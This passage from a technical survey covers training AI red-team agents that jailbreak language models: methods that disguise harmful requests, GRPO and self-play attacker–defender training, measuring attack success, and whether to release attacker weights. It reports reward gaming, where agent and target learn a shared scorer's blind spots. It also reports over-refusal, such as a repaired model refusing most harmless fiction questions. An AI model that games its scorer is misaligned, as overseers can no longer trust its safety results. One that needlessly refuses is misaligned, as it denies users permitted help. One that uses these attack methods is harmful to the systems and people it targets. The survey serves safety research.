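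They adapted an agent from Gemma-2b-it to five other Gemma and Llama models in this way, and the adapted agents succeeded considerably more often than the original agent on the same targets. The store also contains questions that Gemma-2b-it refused, some of which may work on other models. However, the search still depended on the first target. If the new target has a weakness in an area that the first agent abandoned early, the store may hold no questions about it, and two hours of retraining can't add them. An occasional full training run on a new target would show how many weaknesses retraining misses.

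### One agent for many goals or many targets

NVIDIA's agent, which Padmakumar and colleagues described in April 2026, is meant to handle even goals it never trained on. A large model (Qwen3-235B) writes the rubric for the agent's judge, specific examples of each goal, and ways to disguise the request. The agent, built on the much smaller Qwen3-8B, receives the goal with one example and one disguise. It trained with GRPO on 36,220 such prompts.

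The researchers tried two judges in training, a standard Qwen3-8B and the target itself. Letting the target judge its own answers generally produced better agents, though they don't explain why. The tests used other scorers. If the targets had also judged their own answers in testing, comparing them would be harder, because each target would have been scored by a different standard.

| Test | Scorer | Untrained agent | Trained agent |
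| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goals used in training | Qwen3-235B with the rubric | 33.9% | 85% |
| New goals, agent with the best validation result | Detectors in garak | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| New goals, best agent trained on Qwen3-8B | Detectors in garak | 20.9% | 37.8% |

Training helped on new goals, but much less than on the training goals. Part of the drop in success rate from 85% to 29.4% comes from the change of scorer and goals, since the untrained agent's rate also fell. The rest suggests that much of what the agent learned was specific to its training goals. Success on some new goals peaked earlier in training than success on the training goals, which also suggests this. On a few new goals, neither agent ever succeeded because the large model had changed the goal so much while writing the examples that the detector was testing for something else.

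The agent is more general across goals than across targets. Each version trained against one of three target models. On familiar goals, agents trained against other models did worse against Gemma-3-12b-it than against Qwen3-8B, but this difference didn't appear on new goals. Qwen3-8B may be an easier target for this agent than for others because the agent started from that model.

GPT-Red is general across targets. In OpenAI's early experiments with one defender, the agent often settled on a narrow class of attacks, even though the defender was training too. Adding defenders with different strengths encouraged the agent to find each one's weaknesses. The finished agent does this during an attack by revising its attempt after each reply. When Wallace and colleagues tested an attacker with no red-team training, revising succeeded more often than the same number of independent attempts, especially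 when the attacker could make many queries.

This kind of agent adapts to each target during use instead of during training. It needs several queries for every attack on every target, and training it took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. Few developers have that much computation available. To choose between the approaches, developers would need to compare one general agent with a set of tailored agents using the same total computation, and neither paper reports such a comparison.

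### Stronger agents and stronger targets

A general agent may also become less effective as its targets improve. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 combinations of attacker and target in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. The attackers were ordinary language models with their refusals removed. They followed four published attack methods and had not been trained to attack. An attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and a judge not used in the attacks decided whether any attempt had worked.

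The researchers measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. If a is the attacker's score and t is the target's, both as fractions, the capability gap is:

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(q) = log( q / (1 − q) )

The success rate follows an S-shaped curve as δ increases. For the middle of the study's targets, excluding the Llama 2 models and Llama3-8b, the fit was logit(success rate) = 1.73 · δ − 0.79. The table applies this fit to an attacker that scores 62%, about as high as the strongest attacker in the study.

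| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 40% | 68% |
| 62% | 31% |
| 80% | 9% |
| 90% | 2% |

This matters when a developer runs last year's agent on this year's model. The curve predicts that the gain in capability alone would cut the agent's success rate from 31% to 9%, so a fall of that size doesn't show that safety training worked. A more capable attacker might succeed against the new model as often as last year's agent did against the old one.

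The Llama 2 models and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 resisted attacks much better than their capability scores predict, probably because of heavy safety training, though Llama 2 is also known for refusing harmless requests. Later Llama models followed the general trend. Llama 2 was a standard target in 2023 and 2024 research, so success rates from that period may understate how vulnerable other models of similar ability were.

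Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that trained agents may not follow the curve either. The 7-billion-parameter agent in *Learning to Attack and Defend* made large gains through training while its target, GPT-4.1, stayed the same. Training can thus make up for a large gap in general ability, at least on the kind of target the agent trains against. Panfilov and colleagues cite other work in which agents trained on one target transferred poorly to newer ones.

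### When success rates can be compared

Suppose two developers each train an agent on their own model and report attack success rates of 63% and 99%. The difference may come from the targets, the number of attempts, the scorer or luck in training. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) say a comparison is meaningful only if both rates estimate the same kind of quantity and do so accurately.

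The first condition is often not met because of the number of attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Attempts | p = 0.2% | p = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 50 | 9.5% | 39% |
| 500 | 63% | 99% |
| 2,500 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

After 500 attempts, both models look very unsafe, although one fails five times as often as the other. They would look equally unsafe after 2,500 attempts on the safer model and 500 on the weaker one. The scorer's false alarms also add up as attempts increase. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a target that never gave an unsafe answer would still have a 99% chance of at least one reported failure in 500 attempts.

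Published comparisons have made the mistake of giving one method more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for an older one. The study gave its own method 392 answers per request and counted a success if the answer that a scoring model ranked highest was harmful, while the older method got a single answer. Over 392 independent attempts, a 1% chance of a harmful answer on each attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one.

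They also asked Llama 2 7B 160 supposedly harmful questions from another study, unchanged, and drew 50 answers to each with very random sampling. The judge called at least one answer harmful for 83% of the questions. In the original study, the best of the 17 attack methods reached 88% with about the same number of attempts, and many stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, any claim for a trained agent should include this baseline, to show whether training makes the agent's questions succeed more often than repeated plain questions.

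The success rate for single attempts doesn't determine the success rate over many attempts. Two targets can both fail 1% of the time on average, one because it gives an unsafe answer to every question 1% of the time, and the other because it always fails on one question in a hundred and never on the rest. With 500 attempts per question, the attack succeeds at least once on 99% of the questions for the first target and only 1% for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in a further experiment with Llama 2. About 20% of single attempts succeeded across a wide range of sampling settings, but the success rate over 49 attempts rose as sampling became more random. For two results to be comparable, the target's sampling settings therefore have to match too.

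Comparing trained agents on an equal budget means allowing each the same number of answers from its target in training and the same number of attempts in the test. A comparison at a single budget can still mislead, because an agent trained against a resistant target may have nothing to learn from until late in the run. Plotting success against the number of answers used would show whether the less successful agent had levelled off or was still improving.

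### Different scorers and different training runs

Even the same judge can make different errors on different targets. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of each target's answers are unsafe and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. The rates differ because the judge catches 76% of the first target's unsafe answers and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second. They also cite a real case in which two judges often misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful and rarely made that error with other models.

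Separate agents probably make this worse, because each one searches for the errors the scorer makes on that agent's target. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's accuracy for each target. With tailored agents, people should measure it by labeling the targets' answers to the trained agents' questions.

Scorers sometimes differ on purpose, as they do between the Commonwealth Bank's targets in Liu and colleagues' program. Each target's rate can show whether that target is improving if the scorer and budget stay the same, but comparing the rates doesn't give a meaningful ranking of the targets because they measure different kinds of failure.

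Chance in training can also make equally vulnerable targets look different. Suppose the success rates of agents trained with the same settings on the same target have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With one agent per target, the measured rates for two equally vulnerable targets would differ by more than 20 points about one time in six. With five agents per target, this would happen about once in 600 comparisons. Asking more questions with the same agent doesn't reduce this variation, because they all come from the same training run. The assumed 10 points may be too low, since some methods have failed completely in one run and succeeded nearly every time in the next.

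If a developer trains several agents and reports only the best one, the number of agents is part of the budget. The best result from five agents is a reasonable estimate of how badly a target can fail, but it isn't comparable with the result of a single run on another target.

### Tailored questions and shared questions

An agent tailored to one target measures how often that target fails when somebody has searched for its weaknesses, while a shared question set measures how different targets respond to the same requests. A developer comparing models needs both, because a target may handle the shared questions well but have a serious weakness that only its own agent finds.

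The source of the shared questions can change how the target models rank. In tests by Lee and colleagues, questions from untrained GPT-2 succeeded 27% of the time against Starling-7b-beta and 18% against Gemma-2b-it, so Starling-7b-beta looked weaker. Questions from the agent trained against Gemma-2b-it reversed the order, with success rates of 67% for Starling-7b-beta and 85% for Gemma-2b-it. Neither set is wrong, but the second contains questions that training had selected for their effect on Gemma-2b-it.

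A fairer shared set would take an equal number of questions from each target's agent, after removing near-duplicates. Every target would then face some questions tailored to it and many tailored to others. The agent-by-target table already provides this comparison, because the average of each target's column is the whole panel's success rate against that target. A new model added later has no agent on the panel, so it would look somewhat safer than it should until the developer trains one for it.

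Someone also has to read the questions to check that they ask for something unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten questions on political activities that the 17-method study had used as violations of OpenAI's policy. They judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. A helpful model can score badly on such a set without doing anything unsafe.

### When an agent finds nothing

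If a trained agent asks 2,400 questions and none succeeds, its true success rate is below about 0.12% with 95% confidence. That limit applies only to questions drawn from the same agent, so a developer can infer little from it about questions the agent never learned to ask. For example, the novelty method failed completely on Gemma-2b-it, but the GFlowNet agent found questions that succeeded.

The problem remains with much stronger models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, from 2026, resisted every attack in a set that human red-teamers wrote for a 2025 competition. On harder tests that OpenAI kept out of training, which included GPT-Red's strongest attacks, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks.

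A confirmed success is much stronger evidence than a failed search, because one unsafe answer proves that the weakness exists. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming often serves as this kind of existence proof, which doesn't require a success rate. A failed search needs more support. One check is to run the same training on a model with known weaknesses. If the agent fails there too, its training is probably at fault. Passing this check isn't enough, however. The novelty method found successful questions for GPT-2 and Dolly but none for Gemma-2b-it.

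## What is done with the trained agent

A developer who finds real failures usually wants to train the target to stop making them. The simplest way is to pair each unsafe answer with a safer one and fine-tune the target on the pairs. More complex methods keep training the agent as the target changes, or also correct the scorer.

### Repair after testing

Zhang and colleagues tried the simple way on Zephyr-7B-beta, which was helpful but not very safe. Its makers had finished its training with DPO (direct preference optimisation), a method that learns from pairs of answers without a reward model. In the notation used so far, the loss for one pair is:

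−log σ( β · log[ p(y_safe|x) / p_ref(y_safe|x) ] − β · log[ p(y_unsafe|x) / p_ref(y_unsafe|x) ] )

This is the loss that trains a safety reward model, except that β times a log-ratio replaces each score. The ratio is the target's current probability of an answer divided by its probability before this training, p_ref. Lowering the loss makes the safer answer more probable relative to the unsafe one.

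GPT-3.5 had already rated Zephyr's answers to 24,250 single questions, and 3,808 of the answers scored below 3 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write a safer and still helpful answer to each of those 3,808 questions. They added the resulting pairs to about 62,000 general ones, so the new pairs made up about 6% of the data, and repeated the DPO stage.

The red-team agent then held five-turn conversations with the repaired model, which had higher safety scores than before and a much lower flipping rate. Its safety scores also rose on two public sets of harmful questions. But it refused more harmless questions too. On XSTest, a set of 250 safe questions that sound dangerous (such as how to kill a Python process), it refused 40 (16.0%), up from 7 (2.8%) before the repair. Zhang and colleagues write that the repair doesn't cause exaggerated caution, because GPT-4 refused 13.2% and Llama-2-70B-Chat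 26.8%. The comparison is fair, but the repair still made needless refusals nearly six times as common.

The experiment is better evidence about HARM's question bank than about its agent. All 3,808 failures came from the single-turn test, and the trained agent only helped to measure the result. A developer could instead take an unsafe answer that a target gave during a conversation with the agent and pair it with a safer one. Zhang and colleagues didn't try this, so their results can't show whether the agent's conversations make better training material than a list of questions.

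The safety scores weren't an independent measure either, because they came from HARM's own reward model, which was trained partly on GPT-3.5's ratings. GPT-3.5 also picked out the failures and wrote the replacements. A target that learns to answer more like GPT-3.5 might therefore score higher without giving safer answers.

### Training the agent and the target in turn

A list of a target's failures goes out of date once the target changes. MART (Ge and colleagues, 2023) therefore updates the agent and the target together over several rounds. *SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes MART as training the target only on its own answers that are judged safe. The SEAS method also uses the unsafe answers.

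In SEAS, the agent and the target both start from Llama-3-8B without Meta's safety training. Each round, SEAS builds 5,000 prompts from examples of earlier attacks. The agent writes five questions for each prompt, the target answers each question five times, and Llama Guard 2 labels the resulting 125,000 answers. DPO then trains the agent on pairs of questions, one that succeeded and one that failed, and the target on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same question. The agent trains on about 4,800 pairs per round. The target trains on 2,000, mixed with 7,000 to 14,000 general pairs to preserve its other abilities.

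Including the unsafe answers helped a great deal. On SEAS's own test set, attacks on the starting target succeeded 62.2% of the time. After one round, the rate was 21.4% with DPO and 67.9% with supervised training on the safe answers alone. After two rounds, the rates were 11.0% and 32.9%. (The supervised figures also appear in the paper under MART's name, but they come from an imitation of MART's approach within SEAS, so they are weak evidence about the original.)

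After three DPO rounds the rate was 7.0%, lower than GPT-4 Turbo's 15.5%. The more revealing test sets every version of the agent against every version of the target:

| Agent | Starting target | Target after round 1 | Target after round 2 | Target after round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| After round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| After round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
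| After round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

Every agent succeeds less often against the final target than against the starting one, so the target gets better at resisting each agent. But the final agent succeeds against the final target 74% of the time, more often than the starting agent did against the starting target. A developer who saw only the 7.0% result, which comes from fixed questions, would think the work was nearly done.

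Part of the 74% may be false alarms, since Llama Guard 2 also supplied the training signal and the agent had three rounds to learn Llama Guard 2's errors. Another likely reason for the figure is that general data diluted the target's safety training. Either way, an old agent can't show that a repair has worked, so a developer needs to train a new one against the repaired target and then have people read some of the attacks scored as successful.

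### One model in both roles

SEAS updates its agent and target only once per round, while Self-RedTeam, by Liu, Jiang and colleagues, updates them continuously. Self-RedTeam uses self-play, meaning that a single language model acts as both agent and target. This requires memory for only one model, and the agent searches for weaknesses in a target with the same weights.

Each game starts from a short request. Half of the 26,000 requests are harmful, and the other half are harmless requests that look similar. For example, one request asks for a program that deletes government files, and its harmless counterpart asks for a program that reads public ones. The model first acts as the agent and rewrites the request. It has to make a harmful request look less harmful, or a harmless one look suspicious, without changing whether the request is actually harmful. The model then acts as the target and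 answers without seeing how the agent arrived at the question.

The target's reward depends on a guard model's labels and has one part for harm and one for refusal. Both parts have size 1 in the table.

| Question | Target's answer | Harm part | Refusal part | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 | −1 | −2 |
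| Harmless | Useful and harmless | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The agent's reward from the game is the negative of the target's, so the agent also gains when the target refuses a harmless question. Without the refusal part of the reward, a target that refused everything would earn the maximum of +1 every time. When that part is included, over an even mix of harmful and harmless questions, a target that refuses everything averages 1, one that refuses only the harmful ones averages 2, and one that helps with everything averages 0.

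The agent alone also gets a reward if the rewritten question has the same label as the original request, and a penalty if it doesn't. Otherwise it could turn every harmless request into a harmful one, and refusing everything would again be the target's best strategy. Both players also get a small reward for keeping their private reasoning separate from their public text. Because one set of weights is trained on opposite rewards, the program normalises the advantages for each role separately.

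This penalty for needless refusal seems to work. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, attacks from the WildJailbreak collection succeeded 86.4% of the time before training and 48.9% after it, while the model went from answering 94.8% of harmless XSTest questions to answering 96.0%. But the game doesn't reward anything else that makes an assistant useful. With self-play alone, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model won 21.0% of its comparisons with GPT-4o on ordinary instructions, down from 36.9%. Mixing in examples of the original model's answers brought the win rate back up to 38.1%, but raised the success rate of the WildJailbreak attacks from 27.2% to 37.2%.

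Liu, Jiang and colleagues also trained the 14B target on fixed attacks with the same added examples, and WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against it 50.5% of the time. So training against an agent that keeps changing did help on this test, though the two versions of the target did equally well on DAN, another collection of attacks. Self-play takes 44–48% longer than training on fixed attacks.

A target that changes also keeps the agent from settling on one approach. When the target was frozen, GPT-4o put 86.3% of the agent's questions under a single tactic. With self-play, the most common tactic accounted for 29.8%. (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a different problem. In the agent's role it refused to write about a quarter of the attacks, probably because the safety training it shares with the target carried over.)

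The researchers tested unseen attacks using three published methods that adapt to each target. On the 14B model, the attack success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8% for PAIR, which keeps revising a question, and from 17.0% to 10.5% for AutoDAN, which searches by mutation. It fell only from 76% to 66% for X-Teaming, which attacks over several turns. This weakness is expected because Self-RedTeam's games last a single turn.

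### Separate agents and targets

*Learning to Attack and Defend*, from Microsoft, trains the agent and target as separate models, updating each for ten steps at a time with GRPO. The target's reward is 1 minus the agent's attack reward on harmful goals and a helpfulness score on harmless requests. The agent trains alone first, because otherwise the target quickly learns to deflect the agent's weak attacks and both stop learning much.

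The target was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first four rows of the table give attack success rates, and the last two give the share of harmless questions that the target answered.

| Test | Before | Trained with a 7B agent | Trained with a 14B agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| DAN | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
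| Harmless WildJailbreak questions | 99.2% | 95.6% | 88.8% |
| Harmless XSTest questions | 95.6% | 95.6% | 93.6% |

The training goals came from AdvBench, so none of these tests repeats them. The stronger agent made the target safer, but the target also refused more harmless questions. The target improved least on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that people shared online. The researchers suspect this is because the agent had come to use only a few ways of framing its requests, and the target learned to resist those. Two published remedies for falling randomness in GRPO didn't make the agent's requests more varied.

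The paper reports much better safety than Self-RedTeam's, but takes Self-RedTeam's figures from a third study. In that study, Self-RedTeam answers only 82.8% of the harmless XSTest questions, whereas Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report 96.0% for the same starting model. The comparison may therefore involve an earlier version or a different setup.

Markasserithodi and colleagues alternate between training the agent and the target in longer phases. In CHASE, the agent trains against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without seeing any known jailbreaks. The program then collects the agent's successful attacks and trains the target on them with GRPO. An answer that complies earns 0, while a refusal earns at least 0.55, and more if it is well reasoned and points the user to something constructive. This taught the target to refuse 48% of the agent's rewritten requests. It learned slowly because most groups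 of answers were all refusals or all compliance, a problem described in the section on reinforcement learning. A second stage therefore sampled many answers to each request, kept the best refusal and trained the target to imitate it.

CHASE has the best test of unseen attacks. It trained the target only on the agent's questions, then tested it against five published attack methods. The attacks' average overall score, where a refusal counts as 0, fell 43.2%, from 0.479 to 0.272. AutoDAN's score fell the most, by up to 75%, while PAIR's fell by only 20–28%. Attacks translated into languages such as Zulu scored slightly higher than before on one of the two test sets, rising from 0.040 to 0.115. After three full cycles, the average reduction was 76%.

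To test whether the trained agent mattered, the researchers repeated one cycle using attacks from PAIR instead of the agent's. The average reduction was 28.6%, concentrated on PAIR itself. This is good evidence that a trained agent can supply better attacks for repairing a model than a fixed attack method can, although the comparison covers one target and one alternative.

### When both players learn from one scorer

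In each of these methods, the same scorer rewards the agent and determines what the target learns. If the scorer misses harmful answers written in a certain style, the agent gets no reward for eliciting them and stops asking the questions that lead to them. Meanwhile, the target gets full reward for answering in that style. With an accurate scorer, the agent would act as a check on the target, but here neither model is rewarded for exposing the failure.

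Measured safety then improves faster than actual safety. In an invented example, a target gives unsafe answers to 40% of attacks and the scorer catches 90% of those answers, so the measured rate is 36%. After joint training, the target gives unsafe answers to 20% of attacks, all in a style that the scorer catches only 10% of the time. The measured rate is 2%, so the developer reports an eighteenfold improvement, although the actual rate has only halved.

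The penalty for needless refusal can add to the problem. In Self-RedTeam, the guard labels the rewritten question, not the original request. If the agent disguises a harmful request so well that the guard labels it harmless, the target earns 0 for refusing and +2 for any answer that the guard also passes. The agent's reward for keeping the original label partly protects against this, because the agent loses some reward when the guard labels a rewritten harmful request harmless. A developer could also base the refusal part of the target's reward on the original request's known label, but that would be wrong whenever the agent had actually changed the meaning.

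Liu, Jiang and colleagues argue that their gains don't come from exploiting the guard's errors. When they trained with Qwen3Guard instead of WildGuard, WildGuard still rated the results highly, and 8 of 11 safety measures were better than after training with WildGuard. Other judges, a HarmBench classifier and GPT-4o, scored the three adaptive attacks, and the success rates still fell. *Learning to Attack and Defend* also tested its targets with classifiers that weren't used in training.

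These checks make it unlikely that the gains are only an artefact of one guard. They are less convincing about errors that guards share, and the four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were barely better than chance on attacked models' flagged answers. The proof about self-play does not rule out such errors, because it defines a safe answer by the reward model's score, even when that score is wrong. The evidence still lacks a test in which people read answers from the repaired target that the training scorer passed as safe.

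### Repairing the reward model first

Another approach, used in *ARES* by Liang, Ma and colleagues, is to search deliberately for questions on which a target and its reward model both fail. The attacker, called the "Safety Mentor", is an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model with its refusals removed and no red-team training. The program gives it a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic from fixed lists, and it writes a question along with a harmful and a safe answer.

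A separate language-model judge rates the target's own answer, and the reward model scores both that answer and the two prepared ones. The result determines what needs repair:

| Target's own answer | Reward model's error | What to repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | Gives the prepared harmful answer a high score | Reward model |
| Unsafe | None, because it gives the target's answer a low score | Target |
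| Unsafe | Gives the target's answer a high score | Both |

The program draws the topics, personas and so on at random, giving more weight to those that have worked. A success raises an item's weight by up to 20% depending on how harmful the judge rates the answer, and by up to another 20% depending on how highly the reward model scores it. The search therefore favours shared failures (the last row of the table), which a search that rewarded only low reward-model scores would never find.

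Liang and colleagues first fine-tune the reward model to rank safe answers above harmful ones, then use it to train the target on the questions the target had failed. The order matters because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common. If the reward model still gave a harmful answer a score of 6 and a refusal a score of 2, training would make the target give the harmful answer more often.

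They tested this on Qwen3-1.7B with a 4-billion-parameter reward model. The share of completely safe answers rose from 75% to 95% on HarmBench and from 79% to 97% on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests. When they repaired only the target, using 3,000 questions and the original reward model, the shares were 86% and 94%. The full method reached 91% on HarmBench with just 2,000 examples, so more data doesn't explain the difference. These results support repairing the reward model too, at least for one small target. The process took about 13 hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

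Liang and colleagues then ran the search again on the repaired system, and the share of attempts that found a failure fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. They suggest that most of the remaining failures are ambiguous and that removing them would make the target too cautious. But the Safety Mentor uses the same lists in both searches and never updates its weights. The SEAS results show that an old agent's success rate can differ greatly from a newly trained agent's, so 4.3% is best read as the rate at which this particular search still finds failures.

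The method also relies less on the reward model and more on the judge. On 100 answers from the first search, three security researchers agreed with all of the judge's "safe" labels and 96% of its "unsafe" ones, and a second model agreed with 97–98%. This suggests that the failures used in the repair were mostly labeled correctly, but the sample was too small to rule out rare kinds of answers that the judge mislabels, and it included no answers from the repaired target.

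### The price in refused questions

The table shows how often the targets in five of these studies refused XSTest's harmless questions. The last column shows whether the training data included harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Study | Target | Refused before | Refused after | Harmless lookalikes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B-beta | 2.8% | 16.0% | None added |
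| Liu, Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5.2% | 4.0% | Yes |
| *Learning to Attack and Defend*, 14B agent | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.4% | 6.4% | Yes |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 7% | 10% | Yes |
| Markasserithodi and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | – | 55.6% | No |

The studies used different targets and ways of recognising a refusal, so small differences between their results aren't meaningful. But the two targets in the table that trained without lookalikes are clearly the worst, and an experiment in *ARES* suggests that the missing lookalikes are part of the reason. When Liang and colleagues left out FalseReject, a dataset meant to reduce needless refusals, the rate of needless refusals on XSTest was 19% instead of 10%. Safety on StrongREJECT was slightly higher, at 99% instead of 97%, so a developer who looks only at safety would choose the worse mixture. Lookalikes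 may not always be necessary, though. Diao and colleagues used theirs only for testing and report, with a chart, that needless refusals on XSTest didn't rise significantly.

CHASE shows how a badly chosen test can hide false refusals. Its abstract reports none, but that result comes from 100 everyday requests in the Alpaca dataset. The training data included answers to other Alpaca requests, and few requests in the dataset sound dangerous. On XSTest, the same target answered 96% of questions about public figures' privacy but only 8% of harmless questions set in games or stories. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend this as a trade-off for resisting attacks that use fictional framings, which are very common. That may be acceptable for a bank's assistant, but someone writing a crime novel would find the model nearly useless. The target's score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, also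 dropped from 7.42 to 5.50, with most of the drop in reasoning.

### Use on systems in service

These studies repaired models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Developers also use trained agents on systems that people rely on, as the Commonwealth Bank does with its safety filters and OpenAI does with GPT-Red. Some attacks still succeeded against GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's harder tests, so even training at GPT-Red's scale hasn't removed the need for further rounds.

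### Who should have the agent

People other than the developer can also use the agent to find weaknesses, often in models it wasn't trained against. For example, about 65% of the questions from Lee and colleagues' Llama-trained agent also worked on GPT-4o.

More training can make an agent more dangerous to models it wasn't trained against. When Diao and colleagues put their agents' questions to models not used in training, the success rate rose with every round of training, from 16.0% to 66.0% on GPT-4 Turbo and from 6.0% to 56.7% on Llama3-70B-Instruct. The strongest multi-turn agent in *Learning to Attack and Defend* trained against GPT-4.1 and succeeded on 82–89% of HarmBench goals against three smaller models it had not trained against. Open models with their refusals removed do much worse as attackers in that study, so a trained agent's weights would give an attacker something that isn't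 already freely available.

What a research group could release falls into three parts, and they carry different risks.

**The questions** are a fixed list, so outsiders can read them to check whether the reported successes are real. Reading them shows that Lee and colleagues' four hate-speech "successes" were refusals. A developer can also train a model to resist the questions. In SEAS, the starting agent's success rate dropped from 54.9% to 16.4% after one round of this training. But the questions work as they stand on other developers' models until those developers do the same.

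Someone who has the trained agent's weights can use them to generate new questions for new goals, or continue training the agent against another target. Access to the weights would help a small developer who can't afford to train an agent from scratch, but it would help an attacker just as much.

**The code** is unusable without computing power, a scorer and many answers from a target, but other researchers need it to repeat the work. Withholding it gives limited protection. Markasserithodi and colleagues keep their agent private, but their paper includes the agent's reward formula and instructions and names the public model it started from, so a capable group could build something similar.

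The five studies that trained an agent made different choices:

| Study | Released or offered | Withheld or restricted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | Code and prompts | – |
| Diao and colleagues | Training code and a dataset that includes adversarial prompts | – |
| Liu, Jiang and colleagues | Code, with trained models to follow | Users must agree to terms before downloading the models |
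| *Learning to Attack and Defend* | Partly redacted examples | No new datasets |
| Markasserithodi and colleagues | Repaired target and evaluation code | Agent and training data |

Self-play makes the choice harder, because the repaired target and the agent are the same model. Anyone who downloads the safer assistant also gets a trained attacker, and only needs the right instructions to use it. Liu, Jiang and colleagues suggest adding a system prompt that tells the model to refuse such instructions, and running a safety classifier on its inputs and outputs. Both would work on a hosted service, but someone running the weights on their own computer can leave them out. Requiring users to agree to terms doesn't stop a determined user either, though it deters some people and leaves a record of who downloaded the model.

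Because the agent and the target are separate models, a developer can release the target without the agent, as Markasserithodi and colleagues did. Outsiders can then attack the repaired target with their own methods, which tests the repair better than repeating the original attacks. They can't check whether the agent's successes were real, so the developer should publish human labels for a random sample of those successes, with the dangerous details removed. The developer could share the agent with the developers of the models it works on and with a few outside testers. Small developers would then have no ready-made agent, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff when the agent was trained against a leading current model.
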